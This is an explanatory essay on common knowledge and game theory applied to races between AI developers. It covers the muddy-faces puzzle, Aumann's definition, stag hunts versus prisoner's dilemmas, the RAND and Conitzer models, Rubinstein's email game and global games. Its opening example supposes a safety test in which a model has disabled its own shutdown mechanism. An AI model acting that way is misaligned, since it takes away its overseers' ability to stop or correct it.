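# Common knowledge of AI danger, and when public information makes a race worse

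## What is common knowledge, and how does public information differ from private?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the idea to explain why people succeed or fail at acting together. An AI developer that believes racing ahead is dangerous may still race if it cannot count on its rivals to hold back, and whether it can count on them depends partly on what it thinks they know.

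Suppose two such developers, A and B, each run the same safety test on their newest model, find that it has disabled its shutdown mechanism, and keep the result to themselves. Each knows of the danger, but when its managers consider slowing down, they have to guess whether the other developer has seen anything alarming. If an outside tester instead read the result aloud at a meeting both developers attended, nobody would learn more about the models than from the private tests. But A's people and B's people would see each other hear it, and each side would see the other watching.

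After the private tests, the danger is *mutual knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows of it but may not know that the others do, and after the meeting it becomes *common knowledge*. In an everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows until one of them says it out loud. Geurts (2024) illustrates the same contrast with Betty, who can email Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow, or send one message addressed to both. Mutual knowledge has other names. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, calls it shared knowledge, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, calls it private knowledge, even when many people have it.

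### Why it can matter to say what everybody knows

A well-known puzzle shows that the difference can change what people do. It is usually about children with muddy foreheads, but the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes place at a picnic. Several people have eaten barbecued ribs, and some have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Suppose exactly two people, Anna and Ben, are messy. Each can see the other's face, so each already knew that at least one person was messy. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second.

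Before the announcement, Anna couldn't rule out that her own face was clean. If it was, Ben saw only clean faces and didn't know that anybody was messy. So Anna knew that somebody was messy, but she didn't know that Ben knew it. Once the cook has spoken, Anna can work out that if her face were clean, Ben would realise at once that his was messy and wipe it at the first ring. He doesn't, so her face must be messy too. Ben reasons in the same way about her. The argument extends to any number *k* of messy diners, who sit still for *k* − 1 rings and then all wipe their faces at the *k*th.

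Strictly, the diners do not need infinitely many levels of "everyone knows". The paper *Common knowledge revisited* points out that *k* levels are enough, one more than the group had before anyone spoke. (Some problems do need every level; the standard example is two generals who must attack together or not at all.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that the cook must also be telling the truth, or the diners end up with common belief but not common knowledge.

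The story of the emperor's new clothes has much the same structure. In Pinker's reading, the boy who called out that the emperor was naked told the onlookers nothing they couldn't already see. But now they knew that everyone else knew, and their deference turned to ridicule. Pinker also uses the story to explain how people can have common knowledge even though nobody can think through an endless chain of thoughts about other people's thoughts. A conspicuous event, such as a plain sentence spoken in public, gives them the whole chain at once.

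### Lewis and Aumann

The point about conspicuous events goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling studied games such as one in which two partners each name heads or tails and win a prize only if they match. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces Lewis's formal notion of common knowledge to these games. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) used the notion to explain conventions, including those of language, as solutions to coordination problems. On this account, people keep to a convention because they expect others to do so and all prefer it that way.

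Lewis's definition, which Vromen quotes in full, starts from a state of affairs, here the reading of the test result in the room. The danger is common knowledge if three conditions hold. Everyone has reason to believe that the reading took place. The reading gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it took place. And the reading gives everyone reason to believe in the danger. Lewis derived the endless series from these conditions and one further premise, that the people involved have reason to think they share background information and standards of inference. This premise matters because if A suspects that B dismisses such test results as flukes, watching B listen gives A little reason to think that B now believes in the danger.

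Lewis came to regret the name "common knowledge" because the definition doesn't guarantee that what people "commonly know" is knowledge, or even true. Developers could acquire common knowledge, in this sense, of a danger that doesn't exist.

According to Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, the idea entered mainstream game theory only when other theorists later formulated it independently. The standard source is *Agreeing to Disagree*, a four-page article by the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), who needed a precise definition for a theorem about disagreement.

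Aumann begins with a list of all the ways the world might be, which he calls states. What a person can observe sorts the states into cells: she can tell which cell she is in, but cannot tell apart the states inside it. She knows an event when it holds in every state of her cell. To find out what is common knowledge, start from the true state, ω. Add every state that either person cannot tell apart from it, then every state that either person cannot tell apart from those, and go on until nothing new comes in. Call the resulting set M(ω). An event E is common knowledge at ω exactly when

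M(ω) ⊆ E

or in words, when E holds in every state that this chain of doubts can reach.

For example, suppose that the danger from a new kind of model is severe, mild or absent. B's test raises an alarm if the danger is severe or mild, while A's cruder test raises one only if it is severe. Each developer knows how the other's test works. The danger is actually severe, so both alarms go off and both developers know that there is a danger. A also knows that B knows, since B's test raises an alarm whenever A's does. But B cannot tell severe from mild, and if the danger were mild, A would get no alarm and could not tell mild from absent. This chain from severe to mild to absent means that M(ω) contains a state with no danger, so the danger is not common knowledge.

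Now suppose a trusted tester tells both developers together that there is some danger. Both already knew this, but the announcement would let A tell mild danger from none. The chain therefore stops at mild danger, M(ω) shrinks to the two dangerous states, and the danger becomes common knowledge.

The example assumes that each developer knows what the other's test can detect. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes who learns what in it. He is right in theory, but if rivals hide their methods, the list of possible states grows. The chain of reasoning about what each developer knows then has more ways to reach a state in which there is no danger.

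### Public and private signals

Economists call a piece of evidence a signal. A signal is *private* if only one party sees it, and *public* if all parties see it and see each other seeing it. Aumann's example of a public signal is an event where two people are both present and notice each other.

By this standard, information can be published without being public. A report on a website that A and B could each read amounts to two private signals until each has reason to think that the other has read it and expects them to have read it too. Information shared in a closed meeting of six people, however, can be fully public among those six.

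A public signal tells a developer something about the danger and also something about what its rivals have learned. After a private signal, developer A has to infer what its rival B has learned. A might reason that B has probably seen the same thing, since B's models resemble its own and B runs similar tests. Even if that inference is good, A remains unsure, and B remains unsure how sure A is. Some doubt of this sort may always remain. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper on networks of computers that exchange messages, shows that practical systems of this kind cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense. Theorists have worked out an approximate version, common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "gives a probability of at least p".

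### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

How much this matters depends on what the developers stand to gain and lose. Suppose each can either *race*, meaning push ahead at full speed, or *restrain* itself for the sake of safety. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices, one for each developer, where neither would gain by changing only its own choice.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and some dispute the label. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, tests it with a small game and finds that the answer turns on how large the risk is and on whether a second racer adds to it. Say that racing brings the racer a gain of 1, and that each racer inflicts an expected damage of 0.75 on both developers. The payoffs, A's first and then B's, are:

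| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| **A races** | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever B does, A gets 0.25 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race, which is the only equilibrium, and each gets −0.5 when both could have had 0.

A race is a dilemma only if mutual racing is worse for both sides than mutual restraint. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fails this condition in any single round. A player earns 2.4 by playing unsafe against a safe opponent, 2 when both play unsafe, 1 when both play safe and 0.6 by playing safe against an unsafe opponent. Unsafe play is always the better choice in a round, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Game theorists call this a Deadlock. The dilemma appears only over the whole game,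 because unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, and two who always play unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the highest level the risk can reach. The unsafe pair therefore does worse only if *p* is above 9/68, or about 13 percent. Developers who put the risk below that figure would see no reason for either to hold back.

Now go back to A and B, and make the danger greater but of a different kind. One racer is enough to cause an expected damage of 1.5 to each developer, and a second racer adds nothing to it:

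| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| **A races** | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B restrains, A does best to restrain too (0 against −0.5). If B races, A does best to race (−0.5 against −1.5), since the damage will come anyway and racing at least brings A the gain. This is a *stag hunt*, named after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If neither developer randomizes, the game has two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Both developers prefer the one with restraint, but restraining alone is the worst outcome for either.

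Common knowledge of the danger has very different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma it does not encourage restraint, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Knowing more about each other can even stop people from cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both would save their full harvest if they helped each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens later knows that her neighbour is rational and will have nothing more to gain from her once his own corn is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose part of their crop.

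In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do, and B's depends on what it expects of A. The encyclopedia gives the example of a couple, Robert and Liz, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, which she will do only if she expects him to, and so on. If it were common knowledge that both would go, they would know where to meet. In this example, the common knowledge is about what each person will do. Common knowledge of the danger would show both developers that they are in the stag hunt, but both equilibria would still be possible, and each developer would still need grounds for expecting the other to show restraint.

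### Two questions

The first question is when restraint requires common knowledge of the danger, rather than just each developer knowing of it separately. The second is when public information leaves developers, or everyone else, worse off than if less had been public.

Publicity can lead rivals to either equilibrium of the stag hunt, mutual restraint or a race. When a tester reads an alarming result to A and B together, each gains a reason to expect the other to hold back. When A and B hear together that B has tripled its spending on computing power, A gains a reason to expect B to race, B knows this, and both may race although each would have preferred restraint. The Freethinker's *Interview with Steven Pinker* (2026) lists both the laws of the road and economic crashes among the things that common knowledge helps to explain. Drivers keep to one side because they expect other drivers to,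 and in a crash investors sell because they expect other investors to sell. A single announcement might encourage both restraint and racing, since a test that shows a model to be dangerous may also show how powerful it is. A then has to guess whether B will act on the danger or the power.

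## When is competition between AI developers a stag hunt?

Competition between two AI developers is a stag hunt when a lone racer would lose more from the danger than it gains by racing, but a second racer would add so little danger that it does better by racing than by holding back. Both conditions depend on the size and cause of the danger, so evidence about the danger can change which game the developers are playing.

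The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt above both come from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the game theorist Vincent Conitzer. He uses *r* for the expected damage from one racer, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, in units of the gain from racing. In the first game *r* was 0.75, and in the second it was 1.5. If racing carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe twelve times as large as the gain, *r* is 1.2.

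Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so that two racers lower each player's payoff by 2*r*. At *r* = 3/4 this gives the prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 1/4 racing is still the best choice whatever the other player does, but two racers now get 0.5 each, which is better than the 0 they would get by both holding back. At *r* = 3/2 racing lowers the racer's own payoff, so neither player should race. No value of *r* produces a stag hunt here, because racing always adds 1 to the racer's payoff and subtracts *r*, whatever the other player does.

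He then assumes that two self-improving AI projects are no more dangerous than one, as would be true if such AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Under this assumption, the game is a stag hunt at *r* = 3/2.

Conitzer illustrates this case with two tenants in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the materials are that flammable, one tenant's candles will burn down the whole house. Either tenant would leave the candles unlit if they lived there alone. But if the neighbour lights candles anyway, the house is already at risk, and the other tenant might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that both would light candles, since leaving them unlit seems the natural default. His best explanation is that the tenants used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and now that the shops sell only big ones, each still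 expects the other to light them out of habit. He suggests that AI companies may be so used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems that they expect everyone to push ahead with a more powerful one.

### A game between the two extremes

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies somewhere between his two assumptions, but he does not work it out. The two-developer game below extends his analysis by adding a number *k*, from 0 to 1, for the share of *r* that a second racer adds. Setting *k* to 1 gives his first case, and setting it to 0 gives his second. The value of *k* is low if the two developers use such similar methods that the same hidden flaw would ruin both projects, and high if the danger comes mostly from separate acts of carelessness.

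| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −*r*, 1 − *r* |
| **A races** | 1 − *r*, −*r* | 1 − (1 + *k*)*r*, 1 − (1 + *k*)*r* |

If B restrains, A gets 1 − *r* by racing and 0 by restraining, so A should race when *r* is below 1. If B races, most of the damage is coming anyway. By joining in, A gains 1 and adds only *kr* to its own losses, so it should race when *r* is below 1/*k*. Finally, two racers do better than two restrainers when 1 − (1 + *k*)*r* is above 0, which means when *r* is below 1/(1 + *k*). These three borders divide the possible values of *r* into four ranges:

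| Expected damage *r* | With *k* = 1/2 | What the developers face |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + *k*) | Below 2/3 | Racing is best whatever the rival does, and both prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| From 1/(1 + *k*) to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| From 1 to 1/*k* | 1 to 2 | Stag hunt |
| Above 1/*k* | Above 2 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the lowest range of *r*, the game is a Deadlock, as it is in each round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. As *k* falls towards 0, the prisoner's dilemma range shrinks to nothing and the stag hunt range extends to higher values of *r*. As *k* rises towards 1, the stag hunt range disappears. So two developers might agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt, because they disagree about whether their projects would fail for the same reason.

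### How much trust restraint requires

In a stag hunt A needs some confidence that B will hold back. Let *q* be the probability A gives to B's restraint. By restraining, A can expect −(1 − *q*)*r*. By racing, it can expect *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 + *k*)*r*). Restraint is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (1 − *kr*) / ((1 − *k*)*r*)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which restraint is A's best choice. With *k* = 1/2, the threshold is two thirds at *r* = 1.2 and one third at *r* = 1.5.

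Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to race or hold back. At *r* = 1.2, A's expected payoff is −0.6 from restraint and −0.5 from racing, so it races. At *r* = 1.5, the payoffs are −0.75 and about −0.88, so it holds back. A's best choice changes at *r* = 4/3, where the threshold is exactly one half. Game theorists call a choice *risk-dominant* in a symmetric two-player game if it is best when the rival is equally likely to make either choice. In this stag hunt, racing is risk-dominant when *r* is below 4/3 and restraint is when *r* is above it.

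Evidence of danger changes the game by changing *r*. Suppose both developers start at *r* = 0.5, in a race they both welcome, and a safety test raises their estimate to 0.8. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma, where they have a reason to regret racing but no reason to stop. If a further result raises *r* to 1.2, they are in a stag hunt, where restraint becomes possible but each must be at least two-thirds confident that the other will also show restraint. At 1.5 much less confidence is enough, and at 2.5 neither needs any. The same increase in *r* can therefore transform behaviour or leave it unchanged, depending on where the developers started.

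Because *r* is a ratio, it also depends on the prize. If a test shows that a model is twice as dangerous as its developers thought and also twice as valuable, *r* doesn't change. Evidence might also change *k*, for example by showing that both developers' models share a flaw. The game assumes that A and B agree on the danger and that each considers the other's work as risky as its own. A developer that trusts its own safety measures and distrusts its rival's would have different payoffs.

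### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach a similar dividing line by another route. Their players are two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives the smaller amount *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance *x*, which is below one half. The first country's expected payoffs are:

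| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Whatever its rival does, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game has two equilibria, one where both accelerate and a better one where neither does. With illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* = 1. When *c* = 3, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 6 by doing the same and 5 by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 1 at the baseline and 3 by accelerating too.

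The ratio of *c* to the value of the improved chance corresponds to *r* here, and *k* is 0 because one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole cost. So in this model restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. Their model also has no range in which both countries welcome a race, because any increase in one country's chance of being first reduces the other's by the same amount.

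In a second version the countries choose their pace round after round, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *C* be each country's return when both keep to the baseline and *F* the return to one that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

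With the numbers above, a cost of 1 and *p* = 0.9, restraint needs to pay only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. Even this may be hard to find if the faster developer also earns more along the way, and the report does not estimate either return. (Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also model a race that unfolds over time.)

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have an incentive to accelerate until they design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. They add that the United States and China would need to verify each other's commitments. Their model does not fully support the point about common knowledge, because it assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks from the start. It therefore cannot show what would happen if each knew of the danger only privately. It does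 show that even when *c* is high, a country will accelerate if it expects its rival to, so common knowledge would matter if it changed that expectation.

### Which game are developers playing?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing before arguing against it. On this view, AGI would let whoever controls it overpower everyone else, and a rival is already trying to build it or soon will. A country that held back would risk its security without removing the danger. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Supporters of racing also argue that faster progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner, and would give safety researchers more capable systems to study. If those benefits were large enough and the danger small enough, racing would be good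 for both sides and there would be no dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. First they lower mutual racing to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and technical work on AI's goals would prevent only some of them. For example, a war to stop a rival from finishing first could happen even if everyone's AI did as it was told. Next they lower racing alone to 3, because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring domination anyway. Finally they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

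The numbers only rank the outcomes, but only the final step makes restraint better than racing when the rival is restrained. Before that step, the two choices are tied at 3 if the rival is restrained, and racing is still better if the rival races. Some of the benefits included, such as joint safety research and agreed testing rules, would also require more from the two sides than slowing down.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligent AI would give a country a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They also expect a race to undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

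In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to set thresholds for how bad a catastrophe has to be for a race to be a stag hunt. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how a lead affects the outcome, their formulas give a stag hunt when a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. The range has an upper limit because a state that pauses alone might still win and would then avoid the catastrophe. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the symmetric two-developer game cannot produce.

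Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing scientists' warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. They may well be right, but none of this evidence shows whether any government puts the cost above 1.6.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that racing remains the dominant choice and that AI will be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were, because developers can enter the field more cheaply, inspectors have less evidence to work with, and civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But a drone mainly endangers the other side, so its *r*, in the terms used above, is close to 0 for the country that launches it.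 The example is therefore weak evidence about a catastrophe that would strike both sides.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger objection, because it applies however large the shared catastrophe is. Tan argues that if both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, the harm lowers the payoffs from waiting and from deploying AGI equally, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. The two-developer game gives the same result when *k* is 0 and B races. A then gets 1 − *r* by racing and −*r* by restraining, so racing is better by 1 however large *r* is. The cancellation is incomplete if A's own racing adds to the danger. It also fails if B restrains, since A's restraint would then prevent the damage. Tan answers that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his own describes a race already under way,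 in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

Tan and RAND therefore disagree less about the payoffs than about what each side should expect of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a race to AGI had not begun, citing modest government investment and researchers who still moved freely between leading companies. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that the expectation of a race is so hard to change. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run companies building advanced AI, have all said that it poses a huge risk. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause together and persuading others, including China's leader, to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would have a reason to break such an agreement even if he believed the others would keep it. In a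 stag hunt with *k* = 1/2 and *r* = 1.2, the agreement could hold if it left each of them at least two-thirds sure that the others would keep it.

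## Why can two rivals both know of the danger and still race?

In a stag hunt, a developer holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and knowing that the rival also sees the danger may not make it that confident. Suppose A and B have each discovered the danger and write to each other about it. In the standard models of such an exchange, which go back to a problem the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, no number of letters makes them confident enough to hold back.

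### The coordinated attack problem

In Gray's problem, as Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses present it in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, two generals have camped on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. On this particular night, the messenger happens to get through every time.

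General A sends General B a message saying that they should attack at dawn. B receives it, but A doesn't know that, and B realises that A won't attack without knowing it. So B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows of the plan, but B can't tell whether it arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

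A cleverer plan would not help. Suppose one worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message was lost. But then the generals would have attacked with one message fewer, so this was not the smallest number. And the number can't be zero, because B would then attack without ever having heard of the plan.

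*Common knowledge revisited* shows that, under any plan that works, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Messengers who may fail cannot create common knowledge, so the generals never attack.

Distrust plays no part in this. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats the generals as a team with identical goals, playing against nature, which controls the messenger. But the generals' standard is extreme. A developer facing *r* = 1.2 with *k* = 1/2 needs to be only two-thirds confident in its rival, and a handful of confirmed letters might seem more than enough for that.

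### The electronic mail game

The economist Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, replaced the demand for certainty with probabilities and payoffs. His argument carries over to the two-developer game. Let *k* be 1/2, and suppose there are two equally likely states of the world. In the safe state *r* is 0.4, and in the dangerous state it is 1.2. The table shows how much better off A is by racing than by restraining:

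| | If B restrains | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe state (*r* = 0.4)** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Dangerous state (*r* = 1.2)** | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the safe state, A should race whatever B does. In the dangerous state, A should hold back if it believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will hold back too. If a tester told both developers in the same room that the state was dangerous, it would be an equilibrium for both to hold back.

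Now suppose only A has a test that can tell the two states apart. If the test shows danger, A's computer automatically sends B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, so in the dangerous state nine messages get through on average. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent and then decides what to do.

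If A's test shows the safe state, A sends nothing and races.

If B hears nothing, the world is probably safe. The safe state had a prior probability of 0.5, while a dangerous state with a lost first warning had only 0.05. B therefore assigns a probability of 10/11 to the safe state, in which A is racing. This makes racing the better choice for B too. Even if A were certain to restrain in the dangerous state, B would gain about 0.71 by racing.

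Next, suppose A has sent a warning and received no reply. A knows for certain that the state is dangerous. Either the warning got lost, which had a chance of 0.1, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which had a chance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that B never received the warning is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 53%

and a B that never received the warning races. Even if B were sure to restrain after receiving it, A could give no more than 47 percent to B's restraint, which is well short of two thirds. A can expect −0.52 from racing and −0.63 from restraining, so it races.

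Now suppose B has received the warning, sent its confirmation and heard nothing more. B assigns a 53 percent probability to its confirmation having been lost, in which case A is in the position just described and races. So B races too. Next, suppose A has received one confirmation but has heard nothing since sending its second message. A must then assign a 53 percent probability to facing a B that races, so A also races.

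The same argument applies however many messages arrive. When the exchange ends, both developers are waiting for an answer, and each must think it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was lost. Even if twenty messages have arrived, both developers still race, although both know of the danger, both know that both know, and so on for many levels.

Better communication would not help much. If only one message in a thousand got lost, the 53 percent would fall to just over 50 percent, and A still couldn't assign a probability of one half to B's restraint. A greater danger would help, because at *r* = 1.5 the trust threshold is one third, and the 47 percent chance that B received the first warning exceeds it. If B restrains whenever it has received a warning, A restrains whenever it has sent one.

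Adding meetings to the letters may not be enough either. According to *Faulty Communication*, which studies variations on Rubinstein's game, the result also holds for more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all together. Several AI developers that discussed a danger only in smaller meetings might be in this position.

### When each developer has its own evidence

Rubinstein's game depends on an odd chain of automatic replies. It is more natural to assume that each developer runs its own test, with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) analyses situations of this kind, which it calls global games. Chance picks the game from a range of possible games, and each player gets a slightly inaccurate reading of which game it is. For games with two players and two choices each, the paper proves that as the errors shrink towards zero,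 players who keep ruling out inferior choices must end up with the risk-dominant one.

Suppose *k* is still 1/2, *r* can be anything from well below 1 to well above 2, and each developer's reading of *r* is off by at most 0.01. If *r* is 1.2, both developers can tell from their readings that the game is a stag hunt, and each knows that the other can tell. But if A reads 1.20, it can't rule out that B reads 1.18. If B did read 1.18, it couldn't rule out that A reads 1.16. Eleven such steps lead to a reading of 0.98, at which a developer would be certain that *r* is below 1 and so that racing is best whatever the rival does.

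A developer with a reading of 0.98 races. A developer with a slightly higher reading thinks its rival's reading is about equally likely to be above or below its own. If everyone with a lower reading races, the developer can put the probability that its rival will hold back at about one half at most. At a reading of 1.05, the trust threshold is about 90 percent, so the developer races. The same reasoning then applies to successively higher readings, as long as the threshold is above one half.

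Restraint spreads downwards from the other end in the same way. Above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. A developer that reads 1.95 can give at least about one half to its rival's restraint and needs hardly any, so it restrains. The two processes meet where the trust threshold is exactly one half:

(1 − *kr*) / ((1 − *k*)*r*) = 1/2, which gives *r* = 2/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1/2 the cutoff is 4/3, the same value at which restraint becomes risk-dominant. The next table compares outcomes when *r* is common knowledge with outcomes when each developer has only its own slightly inaccurate reading of it.

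| Expected damage *r*, with *k* = 1/2 | Common knowledge of *r* | Private evidence of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both race | Both race |
| From 1 to 4/3 | Both restrain or both race | Both race |
| From 4/3 to 2 | Both restrain or both race | Both restrain |
| Above 2 | Both restrain | Both restrain |

So restraint requires something like common knowledge only when *r* is between 1 and 2/(1 + *k*). In that range, the developers can both show restraint if they share the evidence publicly, but not if each has only its own. Above 2/(1 + *k*), private evidence is enough.

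The width of the range depends on *k*. If the developers' projects would fail for mostly separate reasons and *k* is 0.9, the range runs only from 1 to about 1.05. If one racer causes all the damage and *k* is 0, it runs from 1 to 2. Conitzer's flammable house, with *r* at 3/2 and *k* at 0, falls inside this second range. He attributed the tenants' lit candles to habit. But they might light them even without the habit if each had only a private estimate of how flammable the house is and the chain of doubts reached a house where candles are worth the risk.

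A company's managers seem unlikely to follow eleven steps of reasoning about a rival's test results, but they may not have to. They would also switch at 4/3 if they had no idea what the rival would do and gave even odds to racing and restraint.

The figure may not hold for a race between several companies that can each choose among many speeds. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the theorem to any number of players and choices, for games in which a player has more reason to increase its action when others increase theirs. They still found a single outcome as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of how the errors arise. Predicting the behaviour of five developers would therefore require knowing a good deal about how their tests go wrong.

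### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

A person can know infinitely many things without having a separate thought about each. The philosopher Lederman (2017) knows, for example, that there is not exactly one unicorn, that there are not exactly two, and so on for every number. Nobody has infinitely many thoughts about other people's thoughts, but this doesn't show that restraint would never happen if it required common knowledge. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman doubts that people ever have common knowledge, but he finds this argument against it weak.

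A more practical answer is that common *p*-belief can also be enough for the developers. This means that each developer assigns the danger a probability of at least *p*, assigns a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet first studied the idea systematically in 1989.

Suppose an outside tester, rather than A, discovers the dangerous state and writes to A and B separately, and both know that the tester would write to both. Each letter again has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and nobody confirms receipt. A developer that receives its letter is 90 percent sure that its rival did too. If both letters arrive, each developer is 90 percent sure that both arrived, at least 90 percent sure that the other is 90 percent sure of this, and so on at every further level. The danger is therefore common 0.9-belief. Since 90 percent is above the trust threshold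 of two thirds, there is an equilibrium in which a developer restrains itself whenever it receives the letter.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) makes this change to Rubinstein's game and finds that players with at most mutual knowledge of the game can coordinate on the better but riskier outcome if few enough messages get lost. In the two-developer game at *r* = 1.2, the tester could lose up to a third of the letters.

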